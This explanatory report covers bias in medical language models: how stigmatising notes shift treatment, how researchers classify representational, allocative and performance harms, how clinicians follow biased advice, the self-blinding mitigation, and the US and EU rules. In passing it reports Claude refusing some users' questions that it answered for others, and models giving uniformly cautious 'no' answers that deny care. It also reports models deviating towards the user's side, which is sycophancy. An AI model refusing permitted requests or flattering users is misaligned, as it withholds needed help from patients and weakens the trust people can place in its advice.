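The resulting gap between groups could be much smaller than the harm to each person affected. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller for 60% of patients with neutral notes and 50% of patients whose notes express doubt. If 10% of White patients and 20% of Black patients have notes that express doubt, the model recommends the painkiller for 59% of White patients and 58% of Black patients. The gap between the groups is one percentage point, but such a note lowers each patient's chance of being recommended the drug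 by ten points.

A model could also write the stigmatising sentence that a later model reads, and doctors who check the draft may not remove it. In Zhou's study of AI-drafted notes, clinicians removed a listed term from only 23% of the draft sections that contained one, and they added a new one to 8% of all sections. Many of the listed terms were harmless, so leaving them in was often reasonable. The study also did not follow any phrase from an AI draft to a later decision about the patient.

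Stigmatising language may affect accuracy as well as treatment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that such language in the notes affected the performance of a model that predicts which patients will die.

### Does stereotyped text predict unequal treatment?

Many writers assume that representational bias leads to allocational bias. Ziems and colleagues, for example, call allocational bias "a direct consequence of representational bias" and cite psychological research on prejudice. If this were always true, a hospital could test a model for stereotypes and skip the harder work of checking the model's decisions.

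*CLIMB* (2024), a test of bias in medical models, measures a model's associations without prompting it for a decision. The prompt names a disease and adds "is related to the name:". The test then compares how strongly the model links the disease with names from different groups.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that such scores are a poor guide to what general-purpose models do. It also cites a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its practical use.

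The experiment on stigmatising notes suggests that the same is true in medicine. Besides choosing a treatment, each model filled in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes to a patient, with questions about respect, empathy and whether the patient was likely to exaggerate. The attitude scores fell for every model and every illness, but the largest falls were not where treatment changed most:

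| | Largest effect on treatment | Largest effect on attitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of language | Doubt | Blame |
| Illness | Fibromyalgia | Sickle cell disease |
| Model | Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |

Attitude scores fell most for sickle cell disease, but treatment changed least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable attitude scores, while GLM-5.0 had the most stable treatment decisions.

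One likely reason is that a model had only four treatments to choose from. A more negative view of a patient changes the decision only if it is strong enough to move the model to the next option. Similarly, a change in average scores may not change who gets an intensive care bed. Huang and colleagues suggest that standard protocols for sickle cell pain may also have limited the effect on treatment.

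Research on pain also shows why a finding from one task should not be assumed to hold for another. Young and Matthews describe a study in which half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who believed them rated a Black patient's pain lower. GPT-4 repeated some false claims of this kind in 2023, and its ratings of who was exaggerating their pain varied by race. Yet in another study that Young and Matthews cite, the patient's race and sex did not affect how GPT-4 and Gemini rated pain or recommended opioids in 40 real cases. The versions of GPT-4 may have differed, so the comparison is imperfect.

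Stigmatising text that a model reads can change its decisions, as the experiment with the notes showed, but stereotyped text that a model writes is much weaker evidence about how it will treat patients. To establish a link between the stereotypes a model writes and its treatment decisions, researchers would have to measure both in many models, on the same illnesses, and check whether the models with the strongest stereotypes also had the largest gaps in treatment.

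### Do clinicians follow biased advice?

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether biased advice changes people's decisions. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline about men having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion.

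Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from GPT-2, an early language model. For some of those with advice, the researchers had deliberately trained GPT-2 to suggest involving the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation about what to do or only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

The table shows the results for clinicians as odds ratios. A value above 1 means that they were more likely to send the police to that group:

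| Advice from the model | Black men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men of no stated religion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two values for biased recommendations were statistically significant. A value of 1.54 means that clinicians who sent the police to 40% of white men would send them to about 51% of Black men in the same situation. People without medical training reacted similarly, so clinical experience gave little protection.

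This is good evidence that biased advice can make fair decisions unfair, and weaker evidence that flags solve the problem. Clinicians followed the biased flags much less than the biased recommendations, but the margin of error for Black men in the flag group runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. A flag could therefore still cause a sizeable bias that the experiment was too small to detect.

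Software that reads medical images can mislead clinicians too. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which some models relied on irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw the biased predictions, according to MDedge. It still fell by 9.1% when the software also explained what the models were relying on.

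A later trial tested wrong advice from a newer language model, but the advice did not vary with the patient's identity. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six cases in 2025 and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating a model's answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who saw suggestions without the added errors.

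This result allows a rough estimate for the sore throat case. If the whole fall came from the three cases with errors, each wrong suggestion reduced the doctors' accuracy on that case by about 29 percentage points. GPT-4 was wrong about 36% of Hispanic men and no White men. Doctors who relied on it to the same extent would be about ten points less accurate for Hispanic men than for White men (36% of 29). The real figure could be quite different, because some mistakes are easier to spot than others. But the estimate suggests that a performance disparity in a model could lead to a smaller disparity in doctors' diagnoses.

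Good advice can improve doctors' answers without closing an existing gap between patients. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The patient was either a White man or a Black woman. The doctors answered four questions, saw advice from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman.

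Both groups gained about 18 percentage points, so the advice did not make the doctors' decisions more unequal, but a difference of about 15 points in the woman's favour remained. GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's race or gender, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have noticed biased advice.

The trials that tested bias all used models that researchers had biased on purpose. None gave clinicians the ordinary output of a current language model and then tracked the care real patients received. There is good experimental evidence that biased advice can change decisions, but how often this happens in hospitals is still unknown.

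Biased advice may also affect decisions after people stop using the model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people sorted images in a simulated medical test with help from a biased AI system. When the participants later did the task without help, they kept making the system's mistakes. The task was much simpler than real diagnosis, and the bias did not concern groups of patients. If doctors learn the same way, withdrawing a biased model would not immediately undo its effects. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people picked up less of the bias if they were told beforehand that the system could be wrong.

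## How should a failure that fits several categories be classified?

Anyone who reviews this research has to decide how to label a study like that of Zack and colleagues, which found signs of all three harms. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues gave each of the 38 studies in their table a single label:

| Label | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harm | 20 | AI-generated pictures that show nearly all surgeons as White men |
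| Performance disparities | 8 | Lower exam scores in Chinese than in English |
| Allocative harm | 6 | Advice on heart patients that varies with race or gender |
| No bias | 4 | Equally accurate diagnoses for four racial and ethnic groups |

These totals do not show that representational harm is the most common problem in clinical care. Of the 20 studies with that label, nine examined how AI depicts surgeons, pharmacists and other health workers, mostly in pictures, and three examined letters of recommendation. The review also excluded studies that looked only at the accuracy of answers, which may have lowered the count of performance disparities.

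### Doubtful labels

Several of the review's labels are hard to defend. In 2024, Akuffo-Addo and colleagues found that GPT-4 diagnosed skin conditions more accurately on lighter skin than on darker skin, and the review labels this representational harm. But it labels a similar gap between languages a performance disparity. In that study, Tong and colleagues found that ChatGPT correctly answered 86.25% of 160 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam in English and 81.25% in Chinese. Some researchers count poor performance as representational harm, but under that definition both gaps would qualify.

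The review labels the GPT-4 study by Zack and colleagues only as allocative harm, although its summary of the study mentions GPT-4's stereotyped patients. A reader who searched the table for evidence of stereotypes would miss one of the best examples. They would also miss a 2023 study of psychiatric cases by Heinz and colleagues, in which GPT-3 was more likely to diagnose alcohol use disorder in Native American patients than in White patients. That result matches an old stereotype, but the review labels the study only as allocative harm.

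Another study with an allocative label is the test of 40 real pain cases mentioned earlier, in which Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) found no difference between groups of patients. They did find that Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to recommend strong opioids. The study's row in the table has "Model comparison" where other rows name the affected group.

Two studies of chatbots that recommend doctors are labeled representational. Oca and colleagues (2023) collected 240 recommendations of eye doctors and found that the share of women named by Bing Chat and Bard was below the national share. Parikh and colleagues (2024) collected 672 suggestions for surgeons who operate around the eyes and found that ChatGPT named too few women and Bard too many. These results also concern allocation, because doctors whom chatbots rarely recommend may get fewer patients.

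Two of the eight performance disparities concern medical guidelines. Annor and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini and Microsoft Copilot ten questions about weight-loss treatment, and judged two of Copilot's answers biased towards particular guidelines. Ayinde and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT eight questions about bowel cancer screening, and every answer included advice from at least two professional bodies. Neither study compared groups of patients, and the summary of the second study does not describe a problem. The review also lists a study of ChatGPT's summaries of medical research as representational harm, even though that study's raters found little bias.

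### Where the confusion comes from

One cause is the rule of one label per study, which other researchers avoided. Blodgett and colleagues let a paper count in several categories, and Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they reviewed. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* states that the harms are neither mutually exclusive nor independent.

Another cause is that the review uses performance disparities as the category for results that fit nowhere else. In one study it put there, Amin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 process 750 radiology reports. The output had a higher reading level for White and Asian patients than for Black patients. A higher reading level may mean more detail or just harder words, so the result does not show which patients got the worse text.

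The main problem with allowing only one label is that the three categories describe different aspects of a failure. Allocative harm concerns what people receive, representational harm concerns what a text conveys about them, and a performance disparity concerns how well the model works. A failure can fit all three, just as a car can be red, fast and expensive, so choosing a single label would be arbitrary.

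The researchers' method may have introduced errors. They say they used Gemini to summarise the studies and then checked the summaries themselves, but they do not report how often two people working separately chose the same label.

### When a service works but takes more effort

Shelby and colleagues' term for harm from poor performance, quality-of-service harm, covers more than wrong answers. They divide it into three forms:

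- **Alienation:** the frustration or sense of exclusion people feel when a system does not work for someone like them.
- **Increased labour:** the extra time or effort some people need to get the same result.
- **Service or benefit loss:** a system that is less useful to some people, or of no use at all.

Suppose a clinic's telephone assistant takes down patients' symptoms. A woman with a strong Glasgow accent has to repeat herself four times, but the final transcript is perfect. A test that checked only the transcript would find no disparity, although she had to work harder than other callers and may hang up next time. In research that Shelby and colleagues cite, some Black users of voice technology said they had to change how they spoke to be understood.

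The categories still overlap. Shelby and colleagues list alienation under both representational and quality-of-service harm, and they note that poor service can lead to allocative harm when the stakes are high, as in a job application. They acknowledge grey areas and advise considering several kinds of harm in each case.

### Allocational, stability and latent harm

*mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) divides the harms differently. The researchers tested four small open models on two yes-or-no questions about real hospital patients: whether an emergency patient needs immediate care, and whether an inpatient should get an opioid. Each case had one version with no stated race or gender and 12 that combined four racial groups with three genders (male, female and intersex). The researchers compared the probability of a "yes" across more than 50,000 prompts.

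| Harm | Definition | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational | Unequal distribution of resources, opportunities or quality of care | Whether a group's average probability is higher or lower |
| Stability | Reliable predictions for one group and erratic ones for another | How spread out a group's probabilities are, and how far they move from the version with no identity |
| Latent | A skewed view of a group within the model | Whether the probabilities have a different overall pattern, and whether shifts grow with the model's confidence |

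Their definition of allocational harm includes quality of care, but their measure of that harm does not test quality. A higher average probability of immediate care could mean that a model correctly identifies more emergencies or that it raises more false alarms. Rauh and colleagues would probably treat quality of care as a matter of capability.

Stability harm is closest to a performance disparity, since reliability is part of how well a model works. Adappanavar and colleagues illustrate it with invented scores for four patients in each of two groups, matched so that their medical needs are identical:

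| Group | Scores for immediate care | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95, 0.45, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.70 |

They argue that this model would count as fair under a traditional comparison of selection rates because the averages are equal, but that is true only if the test compares average scores. If a hospital gave immediate care to everyone with a score of at least 0.60, all four patients in group A would get it, but only two of the four in group B would. The selection-rate gap would be 50 percentage points, so the unstable scores would also cause an allocative harm.

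This kind of instability did not appear when the real models had full clinical information. All four scored a perfect 1.00 for equal spread across groups. When the prompt gave only the patient's age and main complaint, BioLlama's score on the triage task fell to 0.36. The kind of harm a model seems to cause can therefore depend on how much of the record it receives.

Latent harm has no close match among the usual categories. Adappanavar and colleagues connect one of their measures to representational harm, but they analysed only probabilities, not text that could describe or insult people. A stereotype could have caused the pattern, but so could a lack of training data about the group.

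The paper usefully measures each harm separately, but then combines the five measures into one overall score. Its exact scores need some caution because it gives two different overall scores for Mistral's triage advice, 0.716 and 0.916.

### Is reliable information a resource?

A model that gives some people less accurate answers can get a different label from each set of researchers:

| Source | Category for less accurate answers |
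|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Allocation harm |
| Rauh and colleagues | Lack of capability fairness |
| Shelby and colleagues | Quality-of-service harm |
| *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* | Representational harm |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat reliable information as something models distribute, so they count its unequal distribution as allocation harm. They count Claude's mocking replies separately, as representation harm. Shelby and colleagues partly agree, because their definition of allocative harm includes withheld information.

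The best argument for this view is that information may be all that a patient gets from a service. A parent who asks a chatbot for a safe dose of paracetamol wants information, not a bed or a scan. If the reply leaves out the maximum dose, she hasn't received what she came for. Rauh and colleagues also include services in their definition of allocational harm, and answering health questions is a service.

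The main argument against treating answers as a resource is that doing so could make the categories useless. If every answer is a resource, every performance disparity is also an allocative harm, and the second label adds nothing. Information also differs from a hospital bed because one patient's correct answer does not leave less for anyone else. This difference matters less than it may seem, because a clinic with plenty of vaccine that offered it only to English speakers would still be distributing it unfairly.

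One compromise is to count refusals as allocative harm and mistakes as performance disparities. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, Claude refused some users' questions that it answered for others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated non-native speakers no more often than users with no biography, so their problem was accuracy. Under this rule, Claude's refusals would count as allocative harm and the other two models' mistakes as performance disparities, even though the same study found both.

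But refusals and mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say a model withholds information when it answers a question correctly for some users but not others, a definition that would include some wrong answers. The missing maximum dose could be a refusal to give medical advice or an error, and the parent cannot tell which.

It may be more useful to ask what the information lets people obtain. If a chatbot tells English speakers about a free lung-screening programme but not Spanish speakers, who may then lose the chance of a scan, that is an allocative harm. If its explanation of how lungs work is less clear in Spanish, calling that a performance disparity is enough. The paracetamol reply is a borderline case because it is clearly a performance disparity, but it is an allocative harm only for those who regard safe dosing advice as a resource in itself.

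### Six questions to ask in order

The published definitions have enough in common to support a set of questions for classifying a failure. The questions combine Rauh and colleagues' definitions with Blodgett and colleagues' advice to spell out each harm, though none of the papers sets them out in this form.

1. **Is there a difference between groups that is too large to be noise?** The comparison should take account of the instability floor and the direction of the changes. It should cover the quality of the answers as well as their wording, because identical advice can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. A single insulting output needs no comparison and can go straight to question 3.
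2. **Does sound medical evidence justify the difference?** If it does, the difference is neither an allocative harm nor a performance disparity. Question 3 still applies, because a model can rightly recommend an HIV test and explain the reason in a demeaning way.
3. **Does the output say something unfair about a group, or leave the group out?** If so, it is a representational harm. The unfairness may be visible only across many outputs.
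4. **Is the output worse for one group?** If so, it is a performance disparity. This requires a correct answer or some other standard of quality, such as whether patients can understand the text.
5. **Does the output change who gets what?** If so, it is an allocative harm. The record should state whether the evidence concerns advice or the care people received.
6. **Who is harmed?** It may be the patient, the person using the model or someone else, such as a doctor who loses referrals.

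The answers to questions 3 to 5 can all be yes for the same finding, so a finding can have up to three labels. Each label needs its own note on the evidence. "Shown" could mean that researchers measured the harm, "possible" that it would follow from a step nobody has tested, and "not shown" that there is no evidence for it. GPT-4's mistakes about the teenager with a sore throat would count as a performance disparity (shown), a representational harm (shown) and an allocative harm (possible).

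Labeling each finding is better than labeling each study, since a study may test several tasks or models. Two people should also label the findings independently and compare their labels, since raters often disagree about bias.

Reviewers can use notes on the evidence to count only the harms that researchers have shown. This reduces the risk that they will give every finding all three labels on the grounds that almost any failure could lead to any harm.

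Definitions of allocative harm differ on whose losses count. Shelby and colleagues define it as withholding things from *historically marginalised* groups, so a model that ranked White men too low in an emergency queue might not qualify. The questions above follow Rauh and colleagues' broader definition, which covers any inequitable distribution. A reviewer who prefers the narrower definition can apply it at question 6, as long as they still record the difference.

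### Three of the doubtful cases

For three of the doubtful studies, the questions give these results:

| Finding | Label in the review | Representational harm | Performance disparity | Allocative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is less accurate on darker skin | Representational | Not shown | Shown | Possible |
| Gemini recommends strong opioids more often than GPT-4 | Allocative | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
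| Bing Chat and Bard recommend too few female eye doctors | Representational | Possible | Not shown | Shown in advice only |

When a model seems less accurate on darker skin, the first question is whether the gap is real, and several tests have been too small to settle it. In *A Comparison of ChatGPT-4 Vision's Diagnostic Accuracy for Inpatient Skin Conditions*, the model correctly diagnosed 43 of 75 images of white patients and 32 of 75 images of patients with darker skin. If skin colour had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 10 of 34 images of the lightest skin and 6 of 34 of the darkest.

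*Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, reports a wider gap for GPT-4o, whose accuracy for melanoma was 71% on the lightest skin and 42% on the darkest. The margins of error suggest that the test included only about five melanomas on the lightest skin and seven on the darkest. All three results favour lighter skin, so they are more convincing together than separately.

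This pattern did not appear in a larger test of a newer model. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used images of 460 skin lesions, 92 in each of five skin-tone groups. The correct diagnosis was among the model's three suggestions for 70% of lesions on the darkest skin and 66% on the lightest. When the model had to classify lesions as cancerous or not, its accuracy ranged from 41% to 66% across the groups and was lowest for the second-lightest. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between groups on their combined measure of performance.

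Which group the model served worse also depends on the type of error. In images taken with a skin microscope, GPT-5.2 recognised 79% of the cancers on the darkest skin and 48% of those on the lightest. But it also raised false alarms about 48% of the harmless lesions on the darkest skin, compared with 36% on the lightest. About half of the lesions were cancerous, so its overall accuracy of 56% was little better than chance. Performing equally across skin tones at that level would still serve patients poorly.

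No medical reason justifies worse diagnosis on darker skin, but part of a gap in accuracy may come from harder cases. Melanoma on the palms, on the soles or under the nails makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. A fair test would compare accuracy on the same diseases in each group.

For the GPT-4 study, "performance disparity" fits best. The review may have chosen "representational" because images of darker skin are under-represented in training data. That under-representation may cause the mistakes, but a wrong diagnosis does not in itself portray dark-skinned people unfairly. Allocative harm is possible because a patient whose cancer the model misses may be treated later, but the review's summary of the study does not mention any effect on treatment.

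**Opioids.** Classification stops at the first question because the difference was between two models, and the researchers found no effect of race or sex in either. With only 40 cases, they could have missed a small effect, so an effect of race or sex should be recorded as "not shown" rather than "ruled out".

The difference could still matter for safety. Gemini also suggested higher maximum daily doses of morphine and oxycodone than the other model, and one of the two may be giving bad advice to everyone. The study had no correct answers to compare their advice with, so it could not show which one.

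A difference between models could become a difference between patient groups if hospitals used different models. Suppose a city's public hospital uses Gemini, its private hospital uses GPT-4, and doctors follow the models' advice. Poorer patients would then get strong opioids more often than richer patients with the same pain, even though each model treated its own patients alike. To show an allocative harm, researchers would need to know which patients each hospital treats and what the right prescription was.

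The evidence on female doctors varies with the chatbot and the specialty. Bard recommended too few women among eye doctors in general and too many among surgeons who operate around the eyes. Both studies compared the recommendations with national figures, but the study of surgeons asked only about the 20 largest US cities, where the share of women may be different. If women entered a specialty more recently than men, a chatbot that favoured doctors with long careers would recommend more men. Whether that would be justified depends on whether longer experience leads to better care.

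If neither explanation accounts for the shortfall, it is an unfair distribution of opportunities. Suppose women make up 40% of a city's eye doctors but get only 25% of a chatbot's recommendations. If 1,000 patients follow its advice, female doctors get 250 patients instead of 400. The studies counted recommendations, not appointments, so they are evidence only about the advice.

Representational harm is also possible, even though the list insults no one, because patients may come to think of eye doctors as men if women are repeatedly missing from such lists. There is no evidence of a performance disparity, because a shortage of women on the list does not show that any group of patients got worse recommendations.

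The failure harms doctors most directly, and a review focused on patients could easily overlook them. It may also harm some patients, such as a woman who would put off an examination rather than see a male doctor.

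## Does the category change what should be measured, fixed or required by law?

The category matters most when a hospital tries to fix a failure, because a remedy for one harm can leave another unchanged or make it worse. If a clinic removes names and ethnicity from every message before its triage model reads it, the model can no longer rank a patient lower for having a Nigerian surname, but it will misread messages in Zulu as often as before. Telling a model to avoid bias can also backfire. When GPT-4 was given this instruction, too many of the patients it invented were women or Black.

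A model can look fair by giving everyone the same cautious answer. Adappanavar and colleagues call such models "clinically inert". Their triage test has 1,020 emergency patients, half of whom need immediate care. A model that said every patient needed immediate care would show no gap between groups but would be wrong about 510 people. On their opioid question, a model that always gave the cautious answer, "no", would treat Black and White patients identically but deny the drug to everyone in severe pain.

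Each harm therefore needs its own measurement and its own remedy:

| Harm | What to measure | A remedy that can help | What the remedy leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | How many patients in need get the care, by group | Hide details that should not affect the decision | Mistakes the model makes whoever the patient is |
| Representational | The wording of each output, and the mix of people across many | Specify the mix, and have a person edit the text | Which patients get a scan or a bed |
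| Performance disparity | Errors in each group, and their direction | Convert the input to a form the model handles better, or retrain the model | Advice that shifts with a patient's identity |

### Closing a gap in accuracy

A performance disparity can sometimes be fixed without retraining the model. In the test described earlier, converting Indian mothers' messages from Latin letters into the native script closed the gap in GPT-4o's triage scores, and this added only one step.

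Retraining is a more general approach. Adappanavar and colleagues retrained their four open models with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. They used 5,440 triage cases and 1,449 opioid cases set aside for training. They report that the retrained models stopped defaulting to one safe answer and became more accurate while staying as fair as before. But the correct answers came from hospital records, so the models may also have learned any undertreatment of pain in those records.

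Retraining can make a model more accurate for every group and still widen the gap between them. Suppose it raises accuracy from 80% to 92% for English speakers and from 70% to 78% for Spanish speakers. The gap grows from 10 to 14 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at the gap would reject the retrained model, even though it is better for both groups. If the hospital looked only at average accuracy, it would miss the wider gap.

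### A copy that cannot see race or gender

When a model's advice shifts with a patient's identity, the obvious remedy is to tell it to ignore identity. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with an alternative they call self-blinding. It works like this:

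1. The model receives a case that states a person's race and gender.
2. It writes a version without them and sends that to a fresh copy of itself.
3. The copy, which has seen nothing else, answers yes or no.
4. The original model reads the copy's answer and makes the final decision.

The researchers used 65 yes-or-no decisions, mostly non-clinical ones such as whether to approve a loan, promote an employee or award a scholarship. One concerned priority for a kidney transplant, but the researchers give no separate results for medical decisions. Each case came in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, plus a blind version that stated neither race nor gender and used "they".

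For each case, they measured how far the model's answer moved from its answer to the blind version. The unit is log odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". A move of 1.34 would take a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a move of 3.85 would take it to 98%. These were the average distances from the blind answer:

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
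| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version with them removed, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three somewhat reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But the models also became more likely to say "yes" overall, particularly when told to imagine not knowing a person's group. A hospital that used such an instruction might narrow a gap in scans between groups but unintentionally change how many scans everyone gets.

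In some cases the instruction reversed the bias. GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship, but when asked what it would have decided if the applicants' gender had not been given, it favoured women by a wider margin.

The large distances for GPT-4.1 do not mean that most of its decisions changed. If a model is 99.9% likely to say "yes", a move of 3.85 towards "no" still leaves it 95.5% likely to say "yes".

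Self-blinding worked much better than the instructions. Once the models had seen a blinded copy's answer, they almost always followed it. Their decisions no longer significantly favoured any racial group or gender, and were closer to the blind answers than under any of the instructions. Christian and Mazor show the size of this fall in bias only in a chart.

For that test, however, the researchers wrote the blinded versions themselves. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy of themselves, they often did not. GPT-4.1 consulted one 24% of the time and Qwen 30% when told to ignore race and gender, but both did so in at most 1% of cases when told not to discriminate. Even after the instruction to ignore race and gender, gendered pronouns remained in 33% of GPT-4.1's messages to its copy and 78% of Qwen's. A hospital would do better to remove these details with ordinary software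 than to rely on the model.

The models did not always adopt the copy's answer. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and another person, both models departed from it more often when it went against the user. The method leaves a record that lets a reviewer see that the model had the blind answer and gave a different one.

The best clinical evidence for blinding comes from the earlier audit of emergency triage, where blinding ended DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women but not the random changes in its ratings. So blinding can remove a consistent bias without making a model reliable. It also hides only the details someone removes, so a blinded note may still describe a patient as a drug-seeker. And a model that reads a blinded copy cannot take pregnancy into account when choosing an acne drug.

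Christian and Mazor also found a problem in how researchers measure bias. Their cases came from an older public set of 9,450 prompts written by a language model. In 91% of the groups of prompts that were meant to differ only by race, something else differed too. One case about a 60-year-old military recruit called a white woman "elderly" and a Hispanic woman "young". A model that preferred the Hispanic recruit might have been responding to the word "young". Christian and Mazor avoided this by writing one template per case and changing only the identity words and the grammar that depends on them.

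### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to software. The relevant part, 45 CFR 92.210, appears in the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online copy of its regulations. It sets three duties:

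- A hospital or other covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify any such tools it uses whose inputs measure one of the six traits.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. All three apply to whoever uses the tool in patient care, not to the company that built it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), any provider paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has to comply.

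The rule does not define "reasonable efforts". The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggested some in a 2025 letter from the previous administration, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*: asking vendors what inputs a tool uses, reading published research, and checking whether the output varies with race, sex or the other traits. That last check is essentially a counterfactual vignette test. The office expected more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. It also expected to examine the use of race more closely than the use of age, because age more often has a sound clinical purpose.

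The letter's examples cover more than allocation. It says a hospital could replace the race-adjusted kidney formula, which reduces Black patients' referrals, with a race-free one. Its other example is a performance disparity: the skin monitor overestimates oxygen in people with darker skin. For this, the letter recommends training staff to look for other signs of breathing trouble. The monitor doesn't use race as an input, so the letter applies the duty more broadly than the rule's wording about inputs might suggest.

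That wording does not fit language models well. A doctor who types "58-year-old Black woman" gives the model three of the listed traits. A note that reveals race through an address or a way of speaking may not count as an input that measures race, and DLA Piper points out that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The general ban applies in both cases, but the duty to look for a problem may apply only in the first.

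The rule's list of traits does not include income, housing or insurance. Some models were found to recommend more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and that gap would fall outside the rule unless it also followed race or another listed trait.

The same regulations also impose a duty relevant to performance disparities between languages. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care. This clearly applies to a discharge leaflet that software translates from English into Vietnamese. It is less clear whether it applies to a chatbot that writes directly in Vietnamese, since there is no English original to translate. A hospital must still take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to its services.

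### What HHS will enforce

In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination, and HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it will not enforce them. GPT-4o's extra mental health assessments for transgender men would therefore be difficult to challenge through HHS.

The second change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Until July 2026, HHS's regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact, so a practice could be illegal because of its effect on a group even if nobody intended that effect. HHS will now pursue only intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent.

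LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. The change did not remove the section on decision support tools, which was still in the regulations in mid-July 2026. But another section of the 2024 rule requires hospitals to follow the specific bans in the Title VI regulations, so the new standard will probably affect how HHS handles racial bias in software.

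Hospitals rarely intend for a language model to be racially biased. A hospital that unknowingly used a model that ranked Black patients too low would be hard to accuse of intentional discrimination. If an audit revealed the bias and the hospital kept using the model, an investigator might treat that as evidence of intent. Some hospitals could conclude that it is safer not to audit their models, but that would conflict with their duty to make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools.

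### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of its duties on the companies that make AI systems. The Act lists some medical uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. AI that is a medical device, or part of one, is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Software intended to suggest diagnoses or treatments often falls into this group.

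The maker of a high-risk system must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough
- check the data for biases that could harm health, violate fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, including accuracy for particular groups where appropriate
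- design the system so that people can oversee it and are aware of the tendency to trust it too much

Hospitals have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning trained staff to oversee the system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review notes that these products include medical devices.

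The amendment also makes bias easier to measure. A company cannot compare its model's accuracy between ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases.

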